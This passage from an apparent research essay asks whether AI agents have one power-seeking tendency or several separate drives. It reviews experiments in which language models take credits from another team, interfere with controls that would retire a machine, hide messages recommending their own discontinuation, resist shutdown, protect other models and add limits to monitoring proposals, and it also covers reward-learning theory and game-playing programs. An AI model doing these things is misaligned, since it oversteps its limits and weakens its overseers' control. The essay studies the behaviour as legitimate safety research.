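In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) ran something close to a devaluation test on ten models, using seven simulated office tasks. In one task, the model had to keep a cloud service from slowing down when its budget ran short. The model could request an extension or break the rules by taking credits from another team. Other tasks offered shortcuts such as using a more privileged account or interfering with the controls that would retire a machine.

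The researchers ran eight versions of every task three times on each model, for 210 trials per version. The models took the shortcut in 86 of the 1,680 trials, or 5.1%. The rates below are from seven of the versions.

| Version of the task | Trials with the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Rules forbid a useful shortcut | 1.9% |
| The same, with vague rules | 6.7% |
| The same, and success is critical | 1.9% |
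| Critical success and existential stakes | 1.4% |
| Rules permit a useful shortcut | 8.1% |
| Rules permit a useless shortcut | 0.5% |
| Rules forbid it, but the official route does not work | 17.6% |

If the models had strong standing drives to gather credits or keep machines running, they should sometimes have done so even when it achieved nothing, especially when they had permission. They did so in only one of 210 trials. They took shortcuts much more often when nothing else would complete the task, while dramatic descriptions of the stakes had no such effect. These results favour calculation over fixed drives as an explanation, at least in these tasks.

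The models' actions also fit this reading. In a review of the 86 cases, 83 clearly involved a shortcut toward the assigned task, and in 74 of those the model had tried the official route first. But a learned rule such as "if the usual tool fails, try another one" would produce the same pattern, just as a simple habit can look like planning in the two-step task. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues do not claim to know the models' motives.

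The models also differed widely. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro each took the shortcut in about 17% of trials and together accounted for two thirds of all cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. In one version of the budget task, the official steps left the model 500 credits short. GLM-5.1 took the missing credits from another team, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortage and left the task unfinished. GPT-5.5 may have valued resources just as much as GLM-5.1 but given more weight to the rule, like a parcel robot that faces a higher penalty.

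In *Propensity Inference*, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) varied more features of the situation at once (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026). They collected over 600,000 responses from 23 models in 11 simulated settings. In one setting, a model sorted messages for a chief executive and could hide one that recommended discontinuing the model. The researchers independently varied twelve factors. Six, such as a threat to the model or whether the misbehaviour could succeed, were "strategic", meaning that an agent pursuing instrumental goals should respond to them. The other six included general instructions, irrelevant text and the date.

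UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* reports how much each factor changed the odds of misbehaviour. Giving a model a goal of its own, or putting its goal in conflict with people's aims, changed the odds by a factor of roughly 1.5. If a model misbehaves in 10% of cases, the odds are 1 to 9, and multiplying them by 1.5 makes them 1.5 to 9, which is a rate of about 14%. Telling the model to avoid actions that people would disapprove of also had a large effect, as did telling it whether to act independently or consult people.

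Strategic factors explained about half of the changes in behaviour, which gives some support to the view that models calculate what serves their goals. But the four most influential factors did not include a threat to the model or the chance that its action would succeed. The chance of success should matter a great deal to an agent that misbehaved only to reach a goal. The models may not have used that information fully, or something besides calculation may have contributed. UK AISI notes that a conflict of goals might also just draw a model's attention to the opportunity to misbehave.

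Järviniemi and colleagues also explain that a low rate of resistance to shutdown is difficult to interpret, because training might have weakened either a model's tendency to preserve itself or its tendency to interfere with any process that people have set up. These two changes would lead to different behaviour when the threat does not look like a shutdown. This is also why an engineer has to check whether a robot that leaves its off switch alone will hide instead.

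Another difficulty is that the researchers' early settings produced almost no misbehaviour, so they adjusted the settings until some appeared. If they had adjusted them using only threatened models, misbehaviour would probably have dropped when they removed the threat, even if the threat had played no part. They therefore tested their adjustments on random combinations of factors and randomly chosen models.

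### Several subgoals in one model

In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) measured five kinds of power-seeking separately. They asked seven models to look after a simulated computer and gave each 400 tasks. An AI judge looked for actions that went beyond what a task required, such as a model giving itself permanent access to the machine. The table shows the judge's average scores, multiplied by 100.

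| Model | Self-preservation | Autonomy | Resources | Changing the environment | Concealment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.7 | 0.3 | 3.7 | 2.6 | 0.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 7.5 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

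A different model scores highest in each column, as we might expect if the subgoals were separate drives, but the scores are so low that a few incidents could change the order. Human reviewers also rejected 11 of the 51 cases the judge flagged. Gemini 2.5 Pro's high score for changing the environment partly reflects confusion, because the model often started later tasks before anyone had assigned them. As with the hundred robots, even reliable differences between models would not show how any one model is organized.

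In some runs, the researchers also told the models that they would be terminated if they passed fewer than 70% of their tests. The judge flagged power-seeking in 14 of 700 tasks without this threat and 7 of 700 with it, so the threat did not increase power-seeking overall. Claude Opus 4.6 did respond to the threat by going back to repair earlier failures, and it openly gave the threshold as its reason. A calculating agent that needed to keep running would do the same, but so would an agent trying to complete the assignment, which was to pass the tests.

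Power-seeking was more common when tasks took longer. The judge flagged 8.7% of tasks that needed 16 to 20 turns, compared with 1.0% of those needing five or fewer. In *Instrumental Choices*, models took more shortcuts when the official route failed. Difficulty therefore seems to matter more than threats, which fits an agent that tries other means when the obvious ones fail. For Gemini, however, long tasks may also have given it more chances to become confused.

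Azarm and colleagues sometimes sent the model a message with a valid security code telling it to abandon its task, and recorded its response separately. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 60% to 70% of the time, on the grounds that somebody was trying to trick it. GPT-5.2 refused about 40% of the time and asked for better proof. A model that believes a message is fake has a reason to ignore it whether or not it cares about keeping its goal, so these refusals are not clear evidence of guarding a goal, one of the subgoals on Bostrom's list.

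GPT-5.5 is the newest OpenAI model tested in these experiments. Companies have since released stronger models, and the results may not hold for them.

### Taking the side of an assigned role

A model can also seem to protect itself because it is playing a role. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) asked 23 models whether a company should replace one AI system with another that had slightly better test scores. Each model judged the same case twice, once as the existing system and once as its replacement. The researchers counted how often it both times favoured the system whose role it was playing.

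Thirteen of the 23 models favoured their own side twice in more than 40% of cases. The rates ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4 Fast that answers without extended reasoning. Newer models were not always more consistent, since GPT-5.2 had a rate of 61.3% and GPT-5.1 had a rate of 20.3%. Random answers cannot explain these results. A model that answered at random would favour its own side twice in 25% of cases and argue against it twice in another 25%, but the models almost never argued against their own side twice.

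Longer reasoning reduced the bias. The rate for gpt-oss-20b fell from 69.8% at its lowest reasoning setting to 37.9% at its highest, and switching on reasoning in Qwen3-8B reduced it from 85.6% to 41.6%. Such drops would occur if favouring oneself were a rule of thumb that further calculation could correct, so they fit the view that drives depend on an agent's limits.

But role-play explains the result at least as well. Neither of the systems in the story was the model that answered, and the replacement had no existing position to lose. A model that argued for whichever side it had been given would get a high score without any interest in survival. The bias also weakened when the researchers described the new system as a continuation of the old one. An agent that cared more about its goals than about one particular copy would react this way, but so would a model that was role-playing and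 had been given a different role.

Instructions can have an even larger effect. In 2025 He and colleagues created the InstrumentalEval tests to study whether reinforcement learning makes language models more likely to pursue instrumental goals. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) reports results on these tests for Qwen3-30B Instruct. The model showed instrumental behaviour, such as avoiding shutdown or copying itself, in 81.69% of cases when a short addition to the prompt encouraged it, and in 2.82% when a short addition discouraged it. Each instruction covers many subgoals at once, so the overall fall does not show whether those subgoals have a common source inside the model.

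This comparison also cannot separate the effects of different training methods, the question He and colleagues raised. Migliarini and colleagues offer a small piece of evidence on it. On their test, the version of Qwen3-30B that developed reasoning skills through reinforcement learning had a rate of 33.2%, compared with 76.6% for the ordinary version. The additional training therefore went with less apparent self-preservation on this measure.

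In a study by University of California researchers, described by Fortune (2026), models also acted to keep one another running, which the researchers call "peer preservation". They suggest that the models may be reproducing patterns from human writing, in which people protect their families and even strangers. They also mention a general aversion to harming other agents. An agent that preserved itself only to finish its own task would have no reason to protect a model that could not help with that task. The study therefore makes imitation a more plausible explanation of some self-preservation too, since human writing contains many examples of both behaviours.

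### Consistency and capability

All these explanations assume that a model's behaviour has a stable pattern to explain. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this by measuring whether models repeat the same mistakes. They divided errors into bias, which is the same every time a model attempts a task, and variance, which changes from one attempt to the next. For squared errors, the incoherent share is

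variance / (bias² + variance)

A robot that always stops three metres to the left of the customer's door has a large bias and no variance. If it stops in a different place each time, sometimes to the left of the door and sometimes to the right, its errors may be all variance. A mistaken goal or a fixed drive should produce bias, because it pushes an agent in the same direction each time.

On every task the researchers measured, the models' failures became more incoherent the longer the models spent reasoning and acting. Larger models were more coherent in some experiments and less coherent in others, and the researchers conclude that scale alone is unlikely to remove the problem. A single case of a model avoiding shutdown during a long task is therefore weak evidence of any lasting tendency. These results count against treating current models as near-perfect maximizers of some hidden goal,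 but they don't favour either the unified or the plural account.

Incoherence can rise with longer reasoning even given the finding that longer reasoning makes models less biased toward their assigned role, because incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance. Suppose a model's squared bias is 9 and its variance is 1, so that 10% of its error is incoherent. If more reasoning reduces the squared bias to 1 and leaves the variance unchanged, the total error falls from 10 to 2, but the incoherent share rises to 50%.

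AISI's experiments did not show models becoming more strategic overall as they became more capable. The more capable models were somewhat more sensitive to conflicts between their goals and people's, though this varied widely between models. There is no clear sign yet that language models are approaching the ideal optimizer.

### Changing one preference and checking the others

In *Consciousness Cluster* (2026), Chua and colleagues report an experiment related to a removal test. They trained GPT-4.1, which normally denies being conscious, on 600 short examples in which it claimed to be a conscious AI with feelings. They then asked it about 20 preferences that the examples had not mentioned.

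Several of these changed together. The model sometimes expressed sadness about being shut down, a desire for more autonomy and lasting memory, and a dislike of people monitoring its reasoning. When the researchers invited it to edit a proposal for monitoring AI systems, it sometimes added limits on the monitoring. Two open-weight models, Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-V3.1, changed in the same directions but less strongly.

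This looks more like the result of a common source than of separate drives, though the source need not be a desire for power. A body would presumably increase what an AI could do, yet the model showed no clear change in whether it wanted one. It did, however, begin to claim that it deserved moral consideration. People who describe themselves as conscious also tend to value survival, privacy and independence, so the model may have learned from human text that these attitudes go together.

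Role-play could also explain the results. When the researchers instructed the original GPT-4.1 to act as if it were conscious, most of the same preferences changed, and by much more. The trained model also remained cooperative and acted on its new preferences only when invited to, so the experiment mostly measured its stated preferences. *When AI Says It Feels* (2026) describes a related experiment that trained models on text about autonomy, inner perception and self-preservation. Because the text combined these themes, the experiment cannot show whether a model trained on one would also pick up the others.

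No published study seems to have trained a single convergent subgoal out of a language model and then measured the others. The shutdown experiments came closest, but they used instructions instead of training, and the researchers did not check whether the models then became less inclined to seek resources or information. The commenter who defended the importance of instrumental reasoning offered a guess, still untested, that clear instructions about shutdown would stop a model from resisting it but not from, for example, reporting its user to the government.

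## Which systems can decide the question

An agent that always chooses the best option shows an observer which option is best, but not by how much. An agent that sometimes errs can show both, as long as it errs less often when the error would be worse. Imperfect agents can therefore be more useful to an experimenter than perfect ones, though not every kind of mistake helps the experimenter count an agent's drives.

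### What mistakes reveal about a goal

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) worked out how much an observer can learn about an agent's reward function from unlimited data on its policy. They assumed that the observer knows the environment, the discount rate and the way the agent chooses. If the agent is optimal, the observer can rule out only the reward functions that would make different actions optimal in at least one state.

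They compared this with a Boltzmann-rational agent, which takes better actions more often but sometimes takes worse ones:

π(a | s) ∝ exp(βQ\*(s, a))

Here π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s, and β sets how reliable the agent is. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as β grows it approaches an optimal agent.

Suppose two parcel robots each have time either to read a map or to charge before a delivery. One values only the delivery, so reading the map is worth 4.0 and charging is worth 3.6. The other also gets a bonus of 0.3 for charging, which raises the value of charging to 3.9.

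| Robot | Lead of the map over charging | How often an ideal version charges | How often it charges if β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values only delivery | 0.4 | Never | 1.8% |
| Also gets 0.3 for charging | 0.1 | Never | 26.9% |

Unlike the ideal versions, the error-prone versions behave differently from one another. An observer who knows β can work out the lead by taking the natural logarithm of the odds that the robot reads the map and dividing it by β. For the robot that values only delivery, the lead is ln(98.2/1.8)/10, or 0.4.

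Skalse and colleagues prove that a Boltzmann-rational policy leaves only two kinds of ambiguity about the reward. One is potential-based shaping, so a potential-based drive toward charging would be as undetectable in this robot's behaviour as in an ideal robot's. The other concerns rewards that depend on chance. If half of all attempts succeed, a reward of 10 for each success has the same average as a reward of 5 for every attempt, so the robot behaves the same way under either.

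The kind of error matters. A robot that picked at random in 5% of cases, whatever the stakes, would charge 2.5% of the time with or without the bonus, so an observer could not learn anything about the size of the lead from its mistakes.

Other biases can also be informative. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated agents with eight kinds of irrationality, including short-sightedness and excessive optimism, in small random environments. For seven of the eight, an observer who knew about the bias could infer the rewards of an agent with some degree of it better than those of a perfectly rational agent. In their driving example, a far-sighted driver behaves the same way whether or not she likes speed, but a short-sighted driver who likes speed starts to pass on the right. However, an observer who mistook systematic biases for random errors could do worse than one who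 ignored the behaviour.

Skalse and Abate (2024) identify similar risks in theory in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. An observer who assumes the wrong β will still rank policies correctly, but other errors in the Boltzmann model can lead to a wrong ranking. They also prove that very different reward functions can produce nearly identical policies, although the proof relies on rewards close to zero, which may be rare in practice.

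An experimenter can also measure the size of an ideal agent's preferences by changing its surroundings. She could attach a penalty to reading the map and raise it until the robot charges instead. The robot that values only delivery will switch when the penalty reaches 0.4, and the one with the bonus will switch at 0.1. Armstrong and Mindermann cite earlier work showing that an observer can determine an optimal agent's reward function, apart from details such as its scale, by watching the agent in enough different environments. For identifying the goal, then, the main benefit of an agent's mistakes is that they save the experimenter some work.

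### A known goal and unknown parts

Even an observer who knows the reward function exactly does not know how many parts compute the agent's choices. One robot might get the values 4.0 and 3.6 from a single calculation, while another gets the same values by adding up the stored strengths of three drives. If both choose with β = 10, both will charge 1.8% of the time, because the probabilities depend only on the values.

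The observer can learn about the parts only from cases where the totals are wrong, such as when the three-drive robot has learned all the routes but still values charging at 1.6 instead of 3.2.

Agents with intermediate limits are probably the most informative. They are capable enough to act on stored estimates but still need them. Added rewards also helped Sorg and colleagues' simulated bird most when its limits were intermediate.

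### How rare such mistakes become

As an agent approaches the ideal, it can make fewer costly mistakes. The regret of a policy is the expected reward it loses in an episode, such as one delivery run, compared with the best policy. Simchowitz and Jamieson (2019), in *Non-Asymptotic Gap-Dependent Regret Bounds for Tabular MDPs*, define the cost of a single wrong action as its gap:

gap(s, a) = V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a)

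This is what the agent loses by taking action a once and acting perfectly afterwards.

The expected gaps in an episode add up to the regret. If later rewards count as much as earlier ones, Q\*(s, a) is the average of R + V\*(s′), where R is the next reward and V\*(s′) is the value of the next state. Each gap is therefore V\*(s) − R − V\*(s′) on average. When we add the gaps over an episode, the values of the intermediate states cancel, just as the potentials do in shaping rewards. This leaves the optimal value at the start minus the expected total reward, which is the regret.

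Now suppose that every mistake caused by a drive costs at least δ and that the agent's regret is at most ε. If N is the number of these mistakes in an episode, then δ × E[N] cannot exceed ε, so

E[N] ≤ ε/δ

If the regret is at most 0.01 per episode and each mistake adds at least 0.5 to it, the expected number of mistakes is at most 0.02 per episode, or one in every fifty episodes.

For example, suppose the three-drive robot knows all the routes and finds a charger with a penalty of 2.7. It should charge, for a gain of 3.2 − 2.7 = 0.5, but it doesn't because its drive to charge is only 1.6. If its regret is at most 0.01, it can meet this situation in no more than one delivery run in fifty.

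The bound allows many more mistakes when they are small. If each one adds only 0.001 to the regret, the same robot can make ten in every episode, and choices between equally good options add nothing. Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017) point out in *Unifying PAC and Regret* that a few severe mistakes and many small ones can produce the same regret. An experimenter studying a nearly ideal agent should therefore look at close decisions, where even a slightly wrong drive can change the choice.

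She can also collect more data. An agent that makes a mistake in at most one of every fifty episodes can still make up to 200 mistakes in 10,000 episodes. Dann and colleagues prove that an agent that keeps learning may never stop making serious mistakes, even if it has the best achievable guarantee on regret. Its total regret can keep growing, though more and more slowly.

### Familiar and unfamiliar situations

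Regret weights each mistake by how often the agent meets the situation, so a mistake in a situation that never arises adds nothing to it. Once the three-drive robot knows all the routes, it chooses correctly if the penalty for charging is below 1.6 or above 3.2. If no penalty in its training fell between those numbers, its fixed drive toward charging would never have added to its regret, so nothing in training would have corrected it. The robot could choose correctly in every familiar building and still show its separate drives in the first building with a penalty of 2.

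Board games provide real examples, because researchers can check a program's moves against an exact solution. AlphaZero, a program that learns by playing against itself, uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate who will win, and a search to examine possible continuations. In *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023) trained AlphaZero on tic-tac-toe, which is simple enough to check every legal position. It learned to play optimally, but many of its estimates of who would win were wrong, especially in positions it had rarely or never visited in training.

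Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, found a similar difference in Chomp. Players take turns removing a square from a rectangular board, together with all the squares below it and to its right, and whoever has to take the top left corner loses. The researchers gave one version of AlphaZero extra training on the moves of an exact solver. On a 10 by 11 board, this version made no mistakes in 60 full games against itself, but from positions reached by random moves, it found a correct move in only 29 of 35 cases.

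In Connect Four, the ordinary version of AlphaZero agreed with a perfect solver on 78.5% of moves in full games, but on only 58.9% of 56 random positions. It made at least one mistake in each of its 60 games. The solver ranks quick wins above slow ones, so some of these mistakes may not have affected who won. Even so, the program was further from perfect play in positions it would not normally reach.

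Someone who only watches an optimal agent may learn little about such positions. Skalse and colleagues show that its behaviour is consistent with almost any rewards in states it never visits. Skalse and Abate show that a reward function inferred in one environment may be badly wrong in another, even if actions have only slightly different effects there. An experimenter therefore has to put the agent in unfamiliar situations to find out what it does there.

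However, a strange choice in a new situation may come from a false belief rather than a drive. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, describe a medical AI that has learned exactly how two treatments affect its usual patients. It then has to treat patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. Bellot and colleagues construct two accounts of the disease that fit everything the AI has observed but favour different treatments for these new patients. If the AI chooses the worse treatment, it may have the right goal and no separate drives, but a false belief about the disease. Before taking an unexpected choice as evidence of a drive, the experimenter should check what the agent expects to happen.

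### Comparing the candidates

A good test subject would have a known goal, make informative mistakes and resemble the more capable systems that people want to understand. No available system meets all three conditions.

| System | Is its goal known? | What it could show | Would the result carry over to more capable systems? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact solvers | Yes | Which choices are perfect | No, their choices contain no evidence about their parts |
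| Near-perfect game players | Mostly, since training rewards winning | Whether rare mistakes follow a pattern | Perhaps to systems that also combine learning with search |
| Small trained agents | The reward is known, but the learned goal may differ | Whether changing one subgoal changes the others | Uncertain, unless a trend holds as agents improve |
| Animals | No | Which actions follow the current worth of an outcome | Doubtful, because evolution shaped their drives |
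| Language-model agents | No | How current systems respond to threats and opportunities | To similar models, but new training may change the result |

Exact solvers are useful mainly as a standard for judging other players. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) uses chess tablebases to find errors in recorded human games, of which databases hold millions. It uses positions with up to six pieces, because tablebases for seven pieces take up more than a hundred terabytes. Researchers could check chess programs the same way, for example to see whether a program that keeps pawns when it should give them up also overvalues having many moves available.

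Near-perfect game players are best examined with limited search, because search can hide what the network has learned. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) reports that AlphaZero played much worse when it chose moves with its network alone. *Impartial Games* (2022) describes a position with a forced checkmate in two moves where the network of Leela Chess Zero, a program similar to AlphaZero, at first favoured a different move, but the search found the checkmate in under a millisecond. An experimenter could reduce the search step by step and record which mistakes appear. But in games like chess, the convergent subgoals have only rough counterparts, such as keeping pieces and having many possible moves.

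Animals and language models have more varied behaviour, but nobody can look up their goals. Researchers can at least run devaluation tests on animals. The language-model results described earlier mostly favoured calculation over strong fixed drives, but role-play and vague instructions could explain some of them. Language models are the closest to the systems that worry people, so experiments on them are still worthwhile even though the results are harder to interpret.

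Small trained agents seem the most promising. An experimenter could train networks to deliver parcels in a simulated building with an off switch, a charger and a map, and compute the best policy exactly. She could then run a removal test on an agent's resistance to shutdown and measure how much the agent still values charging and reading the map. She could repeat this with larger networks and longer planning to see how the results change as regret falls. A steady trend would be better evidence about large networks than a single result from a small one.

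Such an experiment would need unfamiliar buildings as well as familiar ones. In familiar buildings, we should expect the agents to behave increasingly alike as they improve, however they work inside. If they also adjusted all their subgoals correctly in unfamiliar buildings, fixed drives would become a less likely explanation. The agents could still have separate drives whose strengths changed correctly with the situation, and no test of behaviour alone would reveal those.

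### Evidence from inside an agent

Some conclusions about an agent's insides do follow from its behaviour. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that if an agent is competent enough at pursuing many different goals, each with several steps, an observer can recover a model of its environment just by giving it goals and seeing how it starts to pursue them.

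Suppose a robot sometimes fails to open a certain door. An experimenter tells it either to press a red button and then open the door at most 30 times in 100 attempts, or to press a blue button and then open it more than 30 times. A capable robot will press the button that gives it the better chance of following the instruction. By changing the number 30 and seeing where the robot switches buttons, the experimenter can estimate how often the robot succeeds in opening the door. If the true probability of success on each attempt is 0.3, the robot will switch at about 30.

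Let p be the true probability of some result and p̂ the observer's estimate. If the agent can pursue goals with up to n steps, and its chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − f times the best possible chance, then

|p̂ − p| ≤ √(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − f)))

For p = 0.5 and f = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.075 when n = 101 and about 0.0075 when n = 10,001. Richens and colleagues also tested a simpler version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, but the method still recovered the environment with a low average error.

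The original theorem covers agents that never choose at random and fully observe their surroundings. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed both restrictions and showed that the agent needs to be good at far fewer goals than the original theorem required. The theorem does not extend to agents that pursue only immediate results, because Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can be optimal without its choices revealing anything about where actions lead.

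These results rule out one simple version of the plural account. A highly general agent cannot rely only on a few fixed numbers, like the 0.5, 1.6 and 2.0 of the three-drive robot, because its choices must contain detailed information about the world. But the results do not show that the agent calculates everything from one goal. Richens and colleagues point out that their theorem shows only that the policy contains a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that "world model" is ambiguous, and that even a policy can count as containing one implicitly.

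The method also uses only the agent's choices, so it would recover the same model from a robot that plans and from a table that lists the robot's choice for every goal and situation. It therefore can't tell one calculation from several drives when both produce the same behaviour.

Inspecting the agent directly can provide another kind of evidence. Researchers who study the insides of neural networks often look for patterns of activity that represent something in the world, such as the position of a piece on a board. They then alter the pattern and check whether the network acts as if the piece had moved. An engineer could look for a pattern that represents the value of charging, alter it, and see whether the robot's efforts to stay on and read maps change too.

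This method has problems too. Richens and colleagues note that when researchers train a tool to read a network's activity, they may not be able to tell whether the information it finds was in the network or in the tool. Also, a part of the network that affects all three subgoals might be something general, such as memory, rather than a drive toward power.

Inspecting AlphaZero's network revealed conflicting parts that nobody could have seen in its perfect tic-tac-toe play. Grupen and colleagues found that, in some positions, the network favoured a winning move while predicting a loss. However, one part suggests moves and the other estimates the winner, so they are not separate drives toward different subgoals.

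### Whether the question is empty

If no behaviour of an ideal optimizer could show whether it has one tendency or several drives, perhaps there is nothing to disagree about. This is a natural conclusion for someone who describes agents only to predict what they will do. Bellot and colleagues follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett in treating beliefs this way. A bear hibernates as if it believes that cold weather makes food scarce, and this description helps people predict what bears will do as the climate changes, whatever goes on in a bear's head. Similarly, "it seeks power" and "it has drives toward survival, resources and information" could describe an ideal optimizer equally well, and people could use whichever is more convenient.

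However, a question about structure can have a definite answer even if the structure makes no difference to normal behaviour. Two clocks may always show the same time although one has a spring and the other a battery, and the difference matters to anyone who repairs them. Similarly, two robots that always make the same choices can respond differently when an engineer removes a part. Someone who thinks the question is empty could reply that this response is also behaviour, but they would then be conceding that the question has observable consequences, though only in a robot that the engineer has altered and that may no longer be ideal.

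I think whether an existing machine has one tendency or several drives is a real question about its structure. An ideal optimizer, however, exists only as a definition, which requires it to take an action with the highest expected utility but does not specify how it finds that action. The definition therefore does not settle whether the optimizer has one tendency, several drives or neither. Anyone who claims that a perfectly rational machine would have a single drive toward power is making an additional claim about how people will build or train it.
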